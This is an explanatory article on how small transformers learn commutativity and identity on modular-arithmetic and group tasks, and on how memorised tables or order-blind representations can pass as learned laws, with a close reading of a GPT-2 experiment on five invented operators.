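# How transformers learn algebraic laws such as commutativity and identity, and when they rely on shortcuts

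## Algebraic laws, transformers and what a shortcut would be

Addition obeys laws that hold for all numbers. The order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum, adding 0 changes nothing, and a long sum comes out the same however its terms are grouped. Since 2022, researchers have trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, on small problems in arithmetic and algebra, then examined whether the networks had learned such laws or reached the right answers some other way. The problems often involve a single operation on about a hundred symbols, so researchers can list every possible question, and in a few cases they have traced most of the computation from input to answer.

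Much of this work follows a set-up that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Grokking*. They wrote out the full table of an operation, hid a random part of it and trained a small transformer on the rest. The network then had to fill in the hidden entries. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn that 4 comes after 3, or that 0 is special, only from the equations in which the symbols occurred.

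### Operations and their laws

A binary operation takes two elements of a set, in a given order, and returns one element. For a finite set one can write the whole operation out as a table, which mathematicians call a Cayley table. Z_n is the set of whole numbers from 0 to n − 1 under addition modulo n: add as usual, then keep the remainder after dividing by n. (Some papers write C_n.) This is addition in Z_5:

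| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

And this is subtraction on the same five numbers, row minus column:

| − | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **2** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
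| **3** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **4** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

An operator law is a rule that an operation obeys for all inputs, and several are visible in the addition table of Z_5. The table is symmetric across the diagonal from top left to bottom right because addition is *commutative*: a + b = b + a for all a and b. The row and column for 0 copy the headings because 0 is the *identity element*, the element e with e·a = a·e = a for every a. Every row contains a 0, so every number has an *inverse*, a number that combines with it to give the identity (2 + 3 = 0). *Associativity*, the law that (a·b)·c = a·(b·c) for all a, b and c, is harder to see in the table, and confirming it by brute force requires checking 125 triples.

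A *group* is a set with an associative operation, an identity element and an inverse for every element. A group is abelian if its operation is also commutative. Z_5 does not form a group under subtraction. Subtraction is not associative, since (1 − 2) − 3 = 1 while 1 − (2 − 3) = 2. It also has only a right identity, 0, since a − 0 is always a but 0 − a equals a only when a = 0. Nor is it commutative, since 1 − 3 = 3 while 3 − 1 = 2.

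Permutations give groups in which order matters. S_n is the group of all permutations of n objects under composition, which means carrying out one rearrangement after another. It has n! elements (1 × 2 × … × n), so 6 for S_3 and 120 for S_5. Take the letters ABC and two members of S_3, "swap the first two places" and "swap the last two places":

| Order of the two steps | After step one | After step two |
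|---|---|---|
| First two places, then last two | BAC | BCA |
| Last two places, then first two | ACB | CAB |

S_n and the dihedral group D_n are both non-commutative for n ≥ 3. D_n consists of the 2n rotations and reflections of a regular n-gon. For example, turning a triangle and then flipping it leaves its corners in different places than flipping it and then turning it.

An operation can also be commutative without being associative. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) describes a "shuffled sum" table, made by scrambling the answers on one side of an addition table's diagonal, copying them to the mirrored cells, and shuffling the diagonal separately. The resulting operation is commutative by construction, but most triples break associativity. So a network that respects commutativity need not have any of addition's other properties.

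### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads a question as a sequence of tokens. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a transformer that does addition modulo 113. Its input is "a b =", and it gives its answer at the = sign. This network is a convenient example because it has only one layer.

Each token first becomes a vector, here a list of 128 numbers. The *token embedding* depends only on which symbol it is. The *position embedding* depends only on where in the row it stands. The network adds the two, so a symbol t in position i enters as

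x_i = E(t) + p_i.

Training adjusts E and p along with everything else.

*Attention* then moves information between positions. At the = sign, an *attention head* computes a score for each token in the row, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and returns the weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens. Nanda and colleagues' network has four parallel heads, each with its own weights, and adds their outputs to the vector already at the = sign. The *feed-forward layer* then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Most transformers also include *normalisation*, which rescales a vector so that its entries have a standard average or spread, but this network does not. A final matrix converts the vector at the = sign into *logits*, one score for each possible answer,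 and the answer with the highest score is the prediction.

In this one-layer design the order of a and b can enter by one route only, the position embeddings. Suppose the first two positions have the same embedding. A head's score for a then no longer depends on where a stands, nor does the vector derived from it, and the weighted average at the = sign is

[w(a)·v(a) + w(b)·v(b) + w(=)·v(=)] / [w(a) + w(b) + w(=)],

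which stays the same when a and b change places. Everything downstream receives only this vector, so the logits for (a, b) and (b, a) are identical. (Networks with more layers have a second route. Each token can usually draw only on earlier ones, so the second operand's vector can absorb something of the first and not the reverse.)

Power and colleagues found that symmetrical operations such as x + y and x² + y² tended to need less training data than close relatives like x − y. They suggested that a transformer can easily learn a symmetrical function by ignoring position. A plain feed-forward network lacks this advantage. As Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, it typically receives the two operands in separate blocks of input, where 3 in the left block and 3 in the right block have nothing in common.

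### Three explanations for a correct answer

A network that gets nearly all of its addition questions right may hold a *memorised table*, with one stored answer per training question and separate entries for 3 + 4 and 4 + 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts such a table with a rule, using addition modulo 5 (Z_5). A table can store three sums perfectly and still have no answer for 2 + 4, where the rule gives 1.

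The network may instead have learned a *law tied to the operator*, so that swapping the operands leaves the result unchanged when the row contains + but not when it contains −.

The network may instead have an *order-blind representation*, an internal state that is the same for either order of the operands, whatever the operator. This is harmless and even efficient for addition, but it is still a shortcut because the network would also discard the order for subtraction, where order matters. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (Chang, Lin and Wu, 2024) describes an extreme version, the "trivial embedding solution", which also erases the identity token.

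Neither commutativity nor order-blindness produces a sum on its own. That 3 + 4 equals 4 + 3 is useful only if an answer to one of them is already available, so both properties can sit on top of a mere table or on top of a method that really adds. This gives the following predictions:

| | Unseen a + b, with b + a in training | Unseen a + b, with b + a also unseen | a − b and b − a |
|---|---|---|---|
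| Memorised table that keeps order | chance | chance | right if in training, otherwise chance |
| Law tied to + | right | right only if the network can also add | both can be right |
| Order-blind representation | right | right only if the network can also add | one answer for both, so at most one is right |

When n is odd, a − b and b − a differ in Z_n for every a ≠ b. An order-blind network gives the same answer for both, so it can get all n diagonal cells of the subtraction table right but at most half of the others. Its maximum accuracy is (n + 1)/(2n), which is 60% for n = 5 and just over 50% for n = 113.

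An order-blind network could not fit its subtraction training data. If the training set is a random 30% of all subtraction questions, about 30% of the questions in it have their swapped counterpart in the set too. The network must get at least half of these wrong, because it gives the same answer to both orders, which caps its training accuracy at around 85%. So a network that has fitted its subtraction examples cannot be order-blind for subtraction.

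The shortcut can persist only where training never penalises it, especially in networks that see only commutative operations. If a network is trained on addition alone, it will answer every question the same way whether it has learned that + is commutative or ignores operand order for every operator. Distinguishing the two by behaviour requires training the same network on a non-commutative operator as well.

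### How a table can pass for partial learning

Researchers usually test learning by measuring a model's accuracy on questions held out of training. This test can be misleading for commutative tasks, because a held-out pair (a, b) may appear in the training set as (b, a).

For addition modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of all pairs. Of the 113² = 12,769 ordered pairs, 3,830 were in the training set and 8,939 were held out. For a held-out pair (a, b) with a ≠ b, 3,830 of the other 12,768 pairs are in the training set, so the probability that its twin (b, a) is among them is 3,830/12,768, or about 30%.

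A memorised table that ignores the order of the two numbers can answer every held-out question whose twin was in training. The 113 pairs of the form (a, a) have no twin, which lowers the share slightly, and lucky guesses on the remaining questions raise it by about half a percentage point. A network that cannot add would therefore have an expected score of just over 30% with such a table. A table that keeps the order gets almost nothing right. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) reports that, on three splits of exactly this size, such a table got 79, 68 and 79 of the 8,939 held-out sums right, which is under 1% each time.

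The order-blind table's score is always close to the training share. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on 20% of the pairs, *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) on 50%, and Kvinge and colleagues on 80%. With an 80% training share, a model could score 80% on the test set without any ability to add. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) divides the 9,409 ordered pairs modulo 97 into two non-overlapping halves to prevent memorisation of pairs, but a held-out pair with a ≠ b still has an even chance of having its twin in the training half.

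A lookup table that ignores operand order cannot score near 100% at these training shares, so it cannot explain a score that high. Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret, as are networks partway through training.

The obvious remedy is to keep twins out of the test. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) do this in *In-Context Algebra*, where a transformer reads a list of worked products and then completes a new one. In their stricter test, neither the question nor its swapped form appears in the list. Accuracy is still nearly perfect, which rules out copying from the twin. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) kept only one of each pair of twins for addition modulo 53, in a small network that is not a transformer. With half of the remaining pairs in training, test accuracy peaked at 85%, whereas an order-blind table would score at chance. Part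 of the shortfall came from having less data, since the restriction leaves 1,431 pairs instead of 2,809. The network generalised once 80% of those 1,431 pairs were in training.

Removing twins can also impair learning. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained kernel machines, which predict from an example's similarity to the training examples, on every sum modulo 61 except those of the form a + a. Accuracy on the missing sums was 0%. Moving a single random pair from training to test raised one machine's accuracy to 98%, but when they moved pairs together with their twins, accuracy stayed near zero however many they moved. This may not apply to transformers, and Todd and colleagues' result suggests the opposite. Still, a learner that fails on a split without twins is not necessarily a look-up table. A less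 disruptive check is to leave the split random and report accuracy separately for test pairs with and without a twin in training.

### Probes, patching, ablation and grokking

Behaviour is often consistent with several explanations, so researchers also look at internal states. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read information from those states. A successful probe shows that the information is accessible there, but not that the network uses it. Probes can also succeed for uninteresting reasons. To control for this, Kvinge and colleagues, who probed for membership of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the group), trained the same probe on random sets of equal size. Their results varied considerably between training runs, even among networks that predicted the operation well, so one failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

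*Activation patching* copies an internal state from one run of a network into another to see whether the output changes. Todd and colleagues measure the effect as a difference in probability:

effect = P(answer | second run with the state from the first) − P(answer | second run left alone).

A large effect shows that the state causes the answer, at least for inputs like those two, but it doesn't show what rule the state follows. One attention head found with this method copies the answer from an earlier appearance of the same question with its operands swapped, which looks like commutativity. Also examining the head on non-commutative groups showed that it promotes the copied answer even when that answer is wrong.

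*Ablation* removes part of a network or holds it constant to see what depends on it. Nanda and colleagues identified ten directions in the feed-forward layer's activity, which they linked to a method of adding by rotation, and deleted them. The loss, the error measure that training reduces, rose to 5.27, which is worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. So the network needs those directions, but showing what they compute takes separate evidence. In other networks, a spare component may take over and hide the damage. Ablations that keep only the part a theory favours deserve more suspicion. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* averages its look-up table's outputs over all pairs with the same sum, which raises accuracy from under 1% to 100% because the averaging itself uses the correct sums.

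*Grokking* is when a network fits its training data long before it suddenly does well on unseen data. In Power and colleagues' best-known example, division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on unseen questions took nearly a million. The jump is good evidence that the network has moved from stored answers to something more general, but it doesn't show what that is. The delay disappeared when Nanda and colleagues used enough data, and their networks never grokked without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or another form of regularisation. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (Hwang and Park, 2026) reports perfect test accuracy without weight decay, though from a simpler network with 80% of the pairs in training.

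Grokking also makes it possible to look for the order-blind table in a real network, because the network memorises its training pairs long before it generalises. In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the pairs. Throughout training they checked how often the network gave a + b and b + a the same answer, correct or not. An order-blind table would always give both the same answer. Under standard training, the network did not obey the commutative law until it grokked, even on its training pairs, so the answers it had memorised before then depended on order.

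## GPT-2 trained from scratch on five invented operators

Training a network only on addition can't reveal whether it has learned that + is commutative or ignores order for every operator, so Chang and colleagues trained one network on five operators at once. Order matters for three of them and not for the other two. They used the design of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, but set its weights to random values, so the network had no prior training in English or arithmetic. They also gave it a new vocabulary in which every number is one arbitrary token, so ten is a single symbol rather than a 1 followed by a 0.

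Most questions are chains of six numbers with the same operator between them, such as 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 6 =. The network has to produce the answer as the next token, without intermediate steps. Chang and colleagues ran the experiment with numbers from Z_7, Z_11 and Z_13.

Rearranging a chain requires associativity as well as commutativity, because getting from (a + b) + c to (a + c) + b involves regrouping the terms. The shuffled-sum table is commutative but not associative, so it would give different answers for different orderings of the same chain. So "commutativity" in the study means that reordering the six terms doesn't change the result, which for ordinary addition depends on both laws.

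### The operators

The table applies each operator to two orderings of the same six numbers from Z_7.

| Operator | Rule | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 5, 3, 5, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | sum modulo 7 | 0 | 0 |
| ⊕ | a random label, the same for every ordering | r_2 | r_2 |
| ⊖ | number of times the chain reaches zero | 2 | 4 |
| ◁ | the leftmost term | 3 | 6 |
| ▷ | the rightmost term | 6 | 4 |

The ⊕ operator rules out calculation. For each collection of terms, Chang and colleagues drew one of n labels at random and assigned it to every ordering of those terms. Inserting a 0 anywhere leaves the label unchanged, so 0 acts as an identity element. The labels r_0, r_1 and so on are separate tokens that never occur as terms, and no formula leads from 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 to r_2. If a network gives r_2 for an ordering that was not in its training data, it can only have got the answer from another ordering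 of the same terms. With +, the network could instead have added the terms to get 28, which is 0 modulo 7. Any benefit from calculation should therefore appear as better performance on + than on ⊕.

The operator ⊖ goes through a chain of numbers from 0 to 6 and adds 1 at each step unless the next term is larger than the current one. This is equivalent to walking upwards from each term to the next around a clock face numbered 0 to 6 and counting arrivals at 0. The walk from 5 to 3 goes 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, so it adds 1. The walk from 5 to 5 takes a full lap and also adds 1, while the walk from 3 to 5 doesn't reach 0 and adds nothing. A chain of six terms has five steps, so its answer is between 0 and 5.

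The result of a chain of ◁ or ▷ operations depends only on the element at one end. Both operators are associative, and neither has a two-sided identity.

A network that ignored the order of its inputs would do badly on these three operators. For ◁, it would have to give the same answer for all 720 orderings of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and each number comes first in only a sixth of them. It would do better on ⊖, but could still get at most 42% right, because 302 of the 720 orderings give 2 and another 302 give 3. A network that scores near 100% on all five operators therefore cannot have adopted the trivial embedding solution, the shortcut that Chang and colleagues had in mind.

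Treating 0 as an identity everywhere causes far fewer errors. Inserting a 0 changes a ◁ answer only when the 0 goes in front, and a ▷ answer only when it goes at the end, so for each operator five of the six possible insertions leave the answer unchanged. With ⊖, for example, the chain 4, 3, 5, 3, 1 gives 3. Inserting a 0 between 3 and 5 or at the end raises the answer to 4, and the other four insertions leave it at 3. Half of the ◁ test questions contain no 0, so a network whose internal state never changed in response to an inserted 0 could still get about 92% of them right. Only a score well above 92% rules out this half of the shortcut.

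### Which questions were new

For the commutativity test, Chang and colleagues put exactly one ordering of each test collection of numbers into the training set and kept the other orderings for the test. For example, the network might train on 6 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 5 + 2 = 3 and then be tested on 2 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 6. Other collections appear only in training, in many orderings, so the network can learn from them that order doesn't matter. The test measures whether it applies that rule to collections it has seen in only one order.

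For example, in a small sample of the data with 50 questions per task, the training half of the + task has ten orderings each of four collections, four orderings of a fifth, and one ordering each of six more. The test half has nine other orderings of each of those six collections, except the last, which has five.

The identity test works in a similar way. The network trains on a chain of five terms, such as 5 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 3 = 3, and the test inserts a 0 at each of the six possible places. All six versions go together into either training or the test. If they were split, the network could answer the test chains by reordering a chain it had already seen, without having learned anything about 0. Chains in the commutativity task never contain a 0, so the two properties are tested separately.

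A lookup table that ignores the order of terms would pass every commutativity test for + and ⊕, because the training set always includes an ordering of each collection of terms. A table that treats each ordering as a separate entry would score at chance, about 1 in n, which is 14% for Z_7 and 8% for Z_13. High accuracy on + therefore shows that the network connects different orderings of the same terms, but it doesn't show that the network can add.

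### Accuracy as the training set grows

Chang and colleagues set the amount of training data with a scale K. Each training set has 10 × K questions: K for each of the four tasks (commutativity and identity, for + and for ⊕) and 2 × K for each of ⊖, ◁ and ▷. They varied K from 100 to 30,000, giving 1,000 to 300,000 training questions, and always tested on 10,000 questions.

The ◁ and ▷ operators needed the least data to reach 99% test accuracy. Next came ⊖ and the identity tests for + and ⊕, which reached 100% at around K = 1,000. Commutativity needed by far the most data, with accuracy on + and ⊕ passing 99% only when K was between 10,000 and 20,000. By then the same network was also above 99% on the three operators for which order matters, so it had learned to ignore order only for certain operators.

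At K = 3,000, the Z_7 network got 100% of its training questions right but did not reach high accuracy on reordered + and ⊕ chains. Chang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training data, and the later runs support that explanation. A table of memorized answers that ignored order would have passed this test, so the network had evidently stored answers in a form that depended on order, even for these two operators, where order never matters. Tan and Huang found the same in their one-layer transformer before it grokked. Neither network ignored order by default, though the architecture might lead one to expect that.

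Commutativity probably took ten to twenty times as much data as identity mainly because it requires a network to recognise many more variants of each chain. To pass the identity test, a network that knows the answer to a five-term chain has to recognise six variants of it, all with the original terms in the same order. Six different terms can be ordered in 720 ways, and a network that has seen one ordering has to recognise any of the other 719 to pass the commutativity test.

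The ⊖ operator reduces to comparisons between neighbouring terms. There are only 49 possible steps from one term to the next in Z_7, and 169 in Z_13. At K = 1,000 the training set has 2,000 ⊖ chains with almost 10,000 steps in total, so a typical step in Z_7 occurs about 200 times. A network that learns which steps count can evaluate any chain by adding them up. It can't reuse the answer from another ordering, because that answer may be different. Its success on unseen ⊖ chains is therefore the study's best evidence that the network can work out an answer from parts, although Chang and colleagues included ⊖ only as a control.

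There is no such evidence for +. The network's accuracy on + never exceeded its accuracy on ⊕, although only + can be solved by calculation. Chang and colleagues infer that the network relied on commutativity and identity and did not compute sums, which fits the data. They also suggest that language models cannot learn numerical computation unless the input specifies the numerical values. That suggestion is too strong, because the network of Nanda and colleagues also received arbitrary symbols and still learned to add them.

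The comparison is also limited as a test of whether the network adds. Every test question reorders the terms of a trained one, so a network that can recognise reorderings gains nothing by adding as well. The two operators also share their collections of terms and were trained together, so whatever the network learned about the order of ⊕ chains may have helped with + chains, and vice versa. A more direct test would withhold every ordering of some collections from training and ask for their + answers. A network that relied on stored answers would score at chance, so a high score would show that the network was adding. This test would not work for ⊕, because its labels are random and can't be predicted for collections the network hasn't seen.

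### Counting orderings and counting answers

Chang and colleagues support their claim of generalisation by comparing the size of the training set with the number of possible chains. Excluding 0, there are 6⁶ = 46,656 six-term chains in Z_7 and 12⁶ = 2,985,984 in Z_13. The network needed at most 20,000 of them for each commutativity task, so its training did not cover every ordering.

These totals count every ordering separately. Yet all orderings of a collection share one answer under + or ⊕, so the number of answers to learn is the number of unordered collections. For six terms that may repeat, drawn from the n − 1 non-zero numbers, it is the binomial coefficient

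C(n + 4, 6),

which gives 462 for Z_7.

| | Z_7 | Z_11 | Z_13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered chains without 0 | 46,656 | 1,000,000 | 2,985,984 |
| Unordered collections | 462 | 5,005 | 12,376 |
| Average orderings per collection | 101 | 200 | 241 |
| K = 10,000 as a share of ordered chains | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| K = 20,000 as a share of ordered chains | 43% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Training questions per collection at K = 20,000 | 43 | 4 | 1.6 |

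The argument from size is weak in Z_7. A training set of 20,000 chains could cover 43% of all possible chains, and it contains an average of 43 chains for each possible collection of operands. A table with 462 entries per operator would hold every answer, if the network could look up a collection regardless of order.

The case is much stronger in Z_13, where 20,000 chains are less than 1% of the total. Chang and colleagues also report the same range for K, 10,000 to 20,000, across all three groups. Z_13 has 64 times as many ordered chains as Z_7 and 27 times as many collections, but the data requirement stayed within a factor of two. If the network had been learning each collection's orderings separately, it should have needed much more data for Z_13.

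Coverage cannot explain the ⊕ result either, even in Z_7. Each collection's label is random, so seeing other collections in any number of orderings gives the network no information about it. The label appears in only one training question, which the network has to recognise in a different order. The network therefore generalised the rule that order doesn't matter, but it could have memorised all the answers.

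### Two networks built by hand

Chang and colleagues also prove two theorems about what a transformer could do in principle. They show that some choice of weights and embeddings makes the internal state at the = sign independent of the order of the terms, but only when the operator is commutative (Theorem 2.1). They also show that some choice leaves that state unchanged when 0 is inserted into the chain, but only when 0 is an identity for the operator (Theorem 2.2). Both proofs use a network with one attention layer and weights set by hand.

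For Theorem 2.1, each token enters as a vector with two blocks, [w, p]. The block w depends on the symbol and p on the position. (GPT-2 itself adds the two together.) The construction sets the query and key matrices, which normally determine how much attention each token receives, to zero and fills their biases with ones. Every token then gets the same score. With a window of L slots, the unused ones filled with zeros, each slot has weight 1/L. The value matrix passes the vectors through unchanged, so the state at the = sign is a plain average:

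s = [ (1/L) Σ w, (1/L) Σ p ].

The first block works as a tally. For the chain 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 6 = it is

(w_3 + w_4 + 3w_5 + w_6 + 5w_+ + w_=) / L.

The proof assumes the symbol vectors are orthogonal, so a later layer could recover how many times each number occurs, but not where. It could then map these counts to an answer. The counts would work equally well for + and ⊕, since both depend only on how many times each number occurs in the chain.

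The second block contains position information. The construction removes this information by putting −∞, in practice the most negative number the computer can represent, in the position block of the + token. Averaging this entry with ordinary position vectors gives a result that barely depends on them.

But order is already lost without it, because the sum Σp contains the same position vectors however the numbers are ordered. The same holds for ◁ and ⊖, because the attention weights don't depend on the operator. The network in the proof therefore ignores order for all five operators, so the proof does not show that the invariance is limited to commutative ones. To get ◁ right as well, a network would need some way to treat the operators differently, such as a head that averages evenly for + but attends to the first term for ◁.

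The large negative entry has a real function in Theorem 2.2, where the chain changes length. The vectors now have three blocks:

| Token | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero number i at position m | w_i | 0 | p_m |
| The number 0 at position m | 0 | w_0 | p_m |
| + | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

Inserting a 0 together with another + adds nothing to block 1. It adds w_0 to block 2 and extra position vectors to block 3, but the −∞ entries override both, so the state does not change. This effect depends on the operator, because w_0 would remain visible if the operator's token lacked those entries. The state would then show that the chain contains a 0 but not where it is, which is not enough information for ◁ or ⊖.

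These constructions would not work in GPT-2 without changes. The fixed weight 1/L relies on the zeros in the unused slots. If the = sign attended evenly to only the tokens present, each weight would be 1/10 in a five-term chain and 1/12 in a six-term chain, so inserting a 0 would shrink the tally by a sixth. GPT-2 also normalises the input of each attention and feed-forward step, as the lecture slides *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners GPT 2* (2025) describe, and this limits how extreme a value can be. After normalisation, no entry of a vector can be more than √(D − 1) standard deviations from the mean, where D is the number of entries. For the 768 entries of the smallest GPT-2, that limit is about 28, which is large but finite. The learned rescaling that follows is the same for all tokens, so it can't restore an extreme value for + alone.

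A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them. Chang and colleagues explicitly assume that training can reach their weights, and remark that many other settings would also work. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues observe that much past work on what transformers can express uses handcrafted weights or complexity arguments, and that little of it investigates whether such solutions are learnable. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), some hand-built transformers that determine whether a string of bits has an even number of ones rely on design choices that are unusable in standard gradient training. Theory about training itself does exist for simpler networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses what two-layer fully connected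 networks learn when trained to combine elements of a group.

The experiment also shows a gap between what a network can represent and what it learns. At K = 3,000 the network had the same architecture as at K = 20,000, so it was equally able to represent an order-independent state for +. After training, however, it fitted every training question but failed on reorderings.

### Comparing the hidden states

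To see what the network had learned, Chang and colleagues ran the same collection of terms through it in several orderings and recorded the internal state for the answer at each layer. If the network treats the orderings as equivalent, these states should be close together.

They measure the spread by taking the standard deviation of each entry across the orderings and adding up the results. For m orderings with states s_1, …, s_m of D entries each,

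S_std = Σ_k std(s_1[k], …, s_m[k]), with k running from 1 to D.

S_com is the spread under + minus the spread under one of the non-commutative operators:

S_com(+, ◁) = S_std(+) − S_std(◁),

and likewise for ⊖ and ▷. Suppose that states had only two entries, and that two orderings gave (1, 4) and (3, 4) under + but (1, 4) and (5, 0) under ◁. The spread would be 1 + 0 = 1 for + and 2 + 2 = 4 for ◁, so S_com would be −3. A negative value means that reordering the terms moves the state less under + than under the other operator.

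The measure for the identity compares the state s̄ of a chain without 0 to the states s_1, …, s_m of the same chain with 0 inserted at each possible place:

S_dist = Σ_i Σ_k |s_i[k] − s̄[k]|.

S_ide is again the value for + minus the value for ⊖, ◁ or ▷.

Chang and colleagues computed both measures at 13 layers for values of K from 100 to 10,000. As K grew and accuracy improved, S_com and S_ide became more negative. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks, so the 13 layers presumably include the embeddings as layer 1. If so, both measures must be zero there, because the = sign has received nothing from the rest of the chain and its vector is the same for every operator. Differences between the operators can arise only in later layers, as attention brings in the terms.

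We would expect a negative S_com from a network that has tied commutativity to +, but also from almost any network that answers correctly. Under ◁, the chains 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, 5, 5, 3, 5, 4 have different answers, so by the last layer their states must differ enough to produce 3 for the first and 6 for the second. Under +, both answers are 0, and the states may be similar for that reason alone. A network that had memorised the two + questions separately could produce the same pattern. The growth of the gap with K adds little evidence, since accuracy was rising at the same time.

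A comparison within + would avoid this problem by checking whether reorderings of a chain have more similar states than unrelated chains with the same sum. Kvinge and colleagues use this kind of equal-value control. Another option is to restrict the ⊖ side to orderings that share an answer. In the sample data, five of the ten sampled orderings of 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 have the ⊖ answer 3. If the states for those five were still further apart under ⊖ than under +, different answers could not be the reason. Dividing by the typical length of the state vectors would also help, because an operator that produced larger vectors overall would have a larger spread even if its states were no more varied in relative terms.

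This confusion affects S_ide less when the comparison is with ◁ or ▷. Five of the six insertions leave the answer unchanged, so a difference in answers can directly account for only one of the six distances in the sum. That distance alone could still be large enough to make S_ide negative, and separate values for the five insertions that don't change the answer would show whether it is.

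## Representations that ignore order, and networks built to ignore it

Chang and colleagues added operators like ◁ to their data to prevent the network from learning a shortcut called the trivial embedding solution. This shortcut makes a network apply the commutative and identity laws to every operator.

### The trivial embedding solution

The proofs write each token as [w, p], with a symbol block w and a position block p. The shortcut sets every token's position block to zero, so a 3 enters as [w_3, 0] in every position. It also sets both blocks of the identity element to zero, so 0 enters as [0, 0]. If attention then gives every token the same weight, as in the hand-built networks, the state at the = sign is the sum of these vectors, up to a constant factor.

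For the expression "3 + 0 + 4 =", the sum is w_3 + w_4 + 2w_+ + w_=, because the 0 contributes nothing. The table compares this sum with those of related expressions in Z_7. It leaves out the position block, which is always zero.

| Expression | Sum of the vectors | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 = | w_3 + w_4 + w_+ + w_= | 0 |
| 4 + 3 = | w_3 + w_4 + w_+ + w_= | 0 |
| 3 + 0 + 4 = | w_3 + w_4 + 2w_+ + w_= | 0 |
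| 3 ◁ 4 = | w_3 + w_4 + w_◁ + w_= | 3 |
| 4 ◁ 3 = | w_3 + w_4 + w_◁ + w_= | 4 |
| 3 ◁ 0 ◁ 4 = | w_3 + w_4 + 2w_◁ + w_= | 3 |
| 0 ◁ 3 ◁ 4 = | w_3 + w_4 + 2w_◁ + w_= | 0 |

Swapping 3 and 4 leaves the sum unchanged, so the network doesn't have to learn commutativity, and it has to learn only a little for the identity law. The inserted 0 has no effect, but the + sign that comes with it adds another w_+ to the sum, so later layers have to treat one + sign and two + signs alike. They can do this because the symbol vectors are orthogonal, which lets a layer detect w_+ regardless of how many times it was added.

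The same embeddings don't work for ◁, which returns the leftmost term. The sums for 3 ◁ 4 and 4 ◁ 3 are identical, so the network gives both the same answer and gets at least one wrong. The sums for 3 ◁ 0 ◁ 4 and 0 ◁ 3 ◁ 4 are also identical. Two operator signs with only two visible numbers imply that one term was 0, but not which one, so the network can't determine whether the answer is 3 or 0.

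### The best possible score without order

An order-blind network can still get many answers right in a non-commutative group, because some pairs of elements commute anyway. Let P be the share of all ordered pairs (a, b) for which a·b = b·a. As with subtraction, the network can get all of these right but at most half of the others, so its best possible accuracy on the full table is

P + (1 − P)/2 = (1 + P)/2.

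In a finite group, P equals the number of conjugacy classes divided by the number of elements. Two elements g and h are in the same class if h = x·g·x⁻¹ for some x in the group. In S_n, two permutations are in the same class exactly when they have the same number of cycles of each length, so the three swaps in S_3 form one class.

The formula follows from counting the commuting pairs class by class. In a group with N elements, let g be an element whose class has c members. As x runs through the group, x·g·x⁻¹ equals each member of the class equally often, so N/c times each. It equals g exactly when x commutes with g, so g commutes with N/c elements. The c members of the class therefore contribute c × N/c = N commuting pairs. With k classes, there are kN commuting pairs out of N², so P = k/N.

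| Operation | Elements | Conjugacy classes | P | Best order-blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition in S_3 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 75% |
| Composition in D_4 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 81.25% |
| Composition in S_5 | 120 | 7 | 5.8% | 52.9% |
| Subtraction modulo 113 | 113 | none (not a group) | 0.9% | 50.4% |

For subtraction modulo 113, P is simply the share of pairs with a = b, which is 1/113.

An order-blind network can't score higher on any finite non-commutative group than it can on D_4. In any such group, at most a quarter of the elements commute with everything, and each of the others commutes with at most half of the group. P is therefore at most 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8, the value for D_4. A score above 81.25% on the full table of any finite non-commutative group therefore rules out an order-blind network. For S_5, any score clearly above 53% is enough, so S_5 is a much more sensitive test.

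### A plain sum is enough for modular addition

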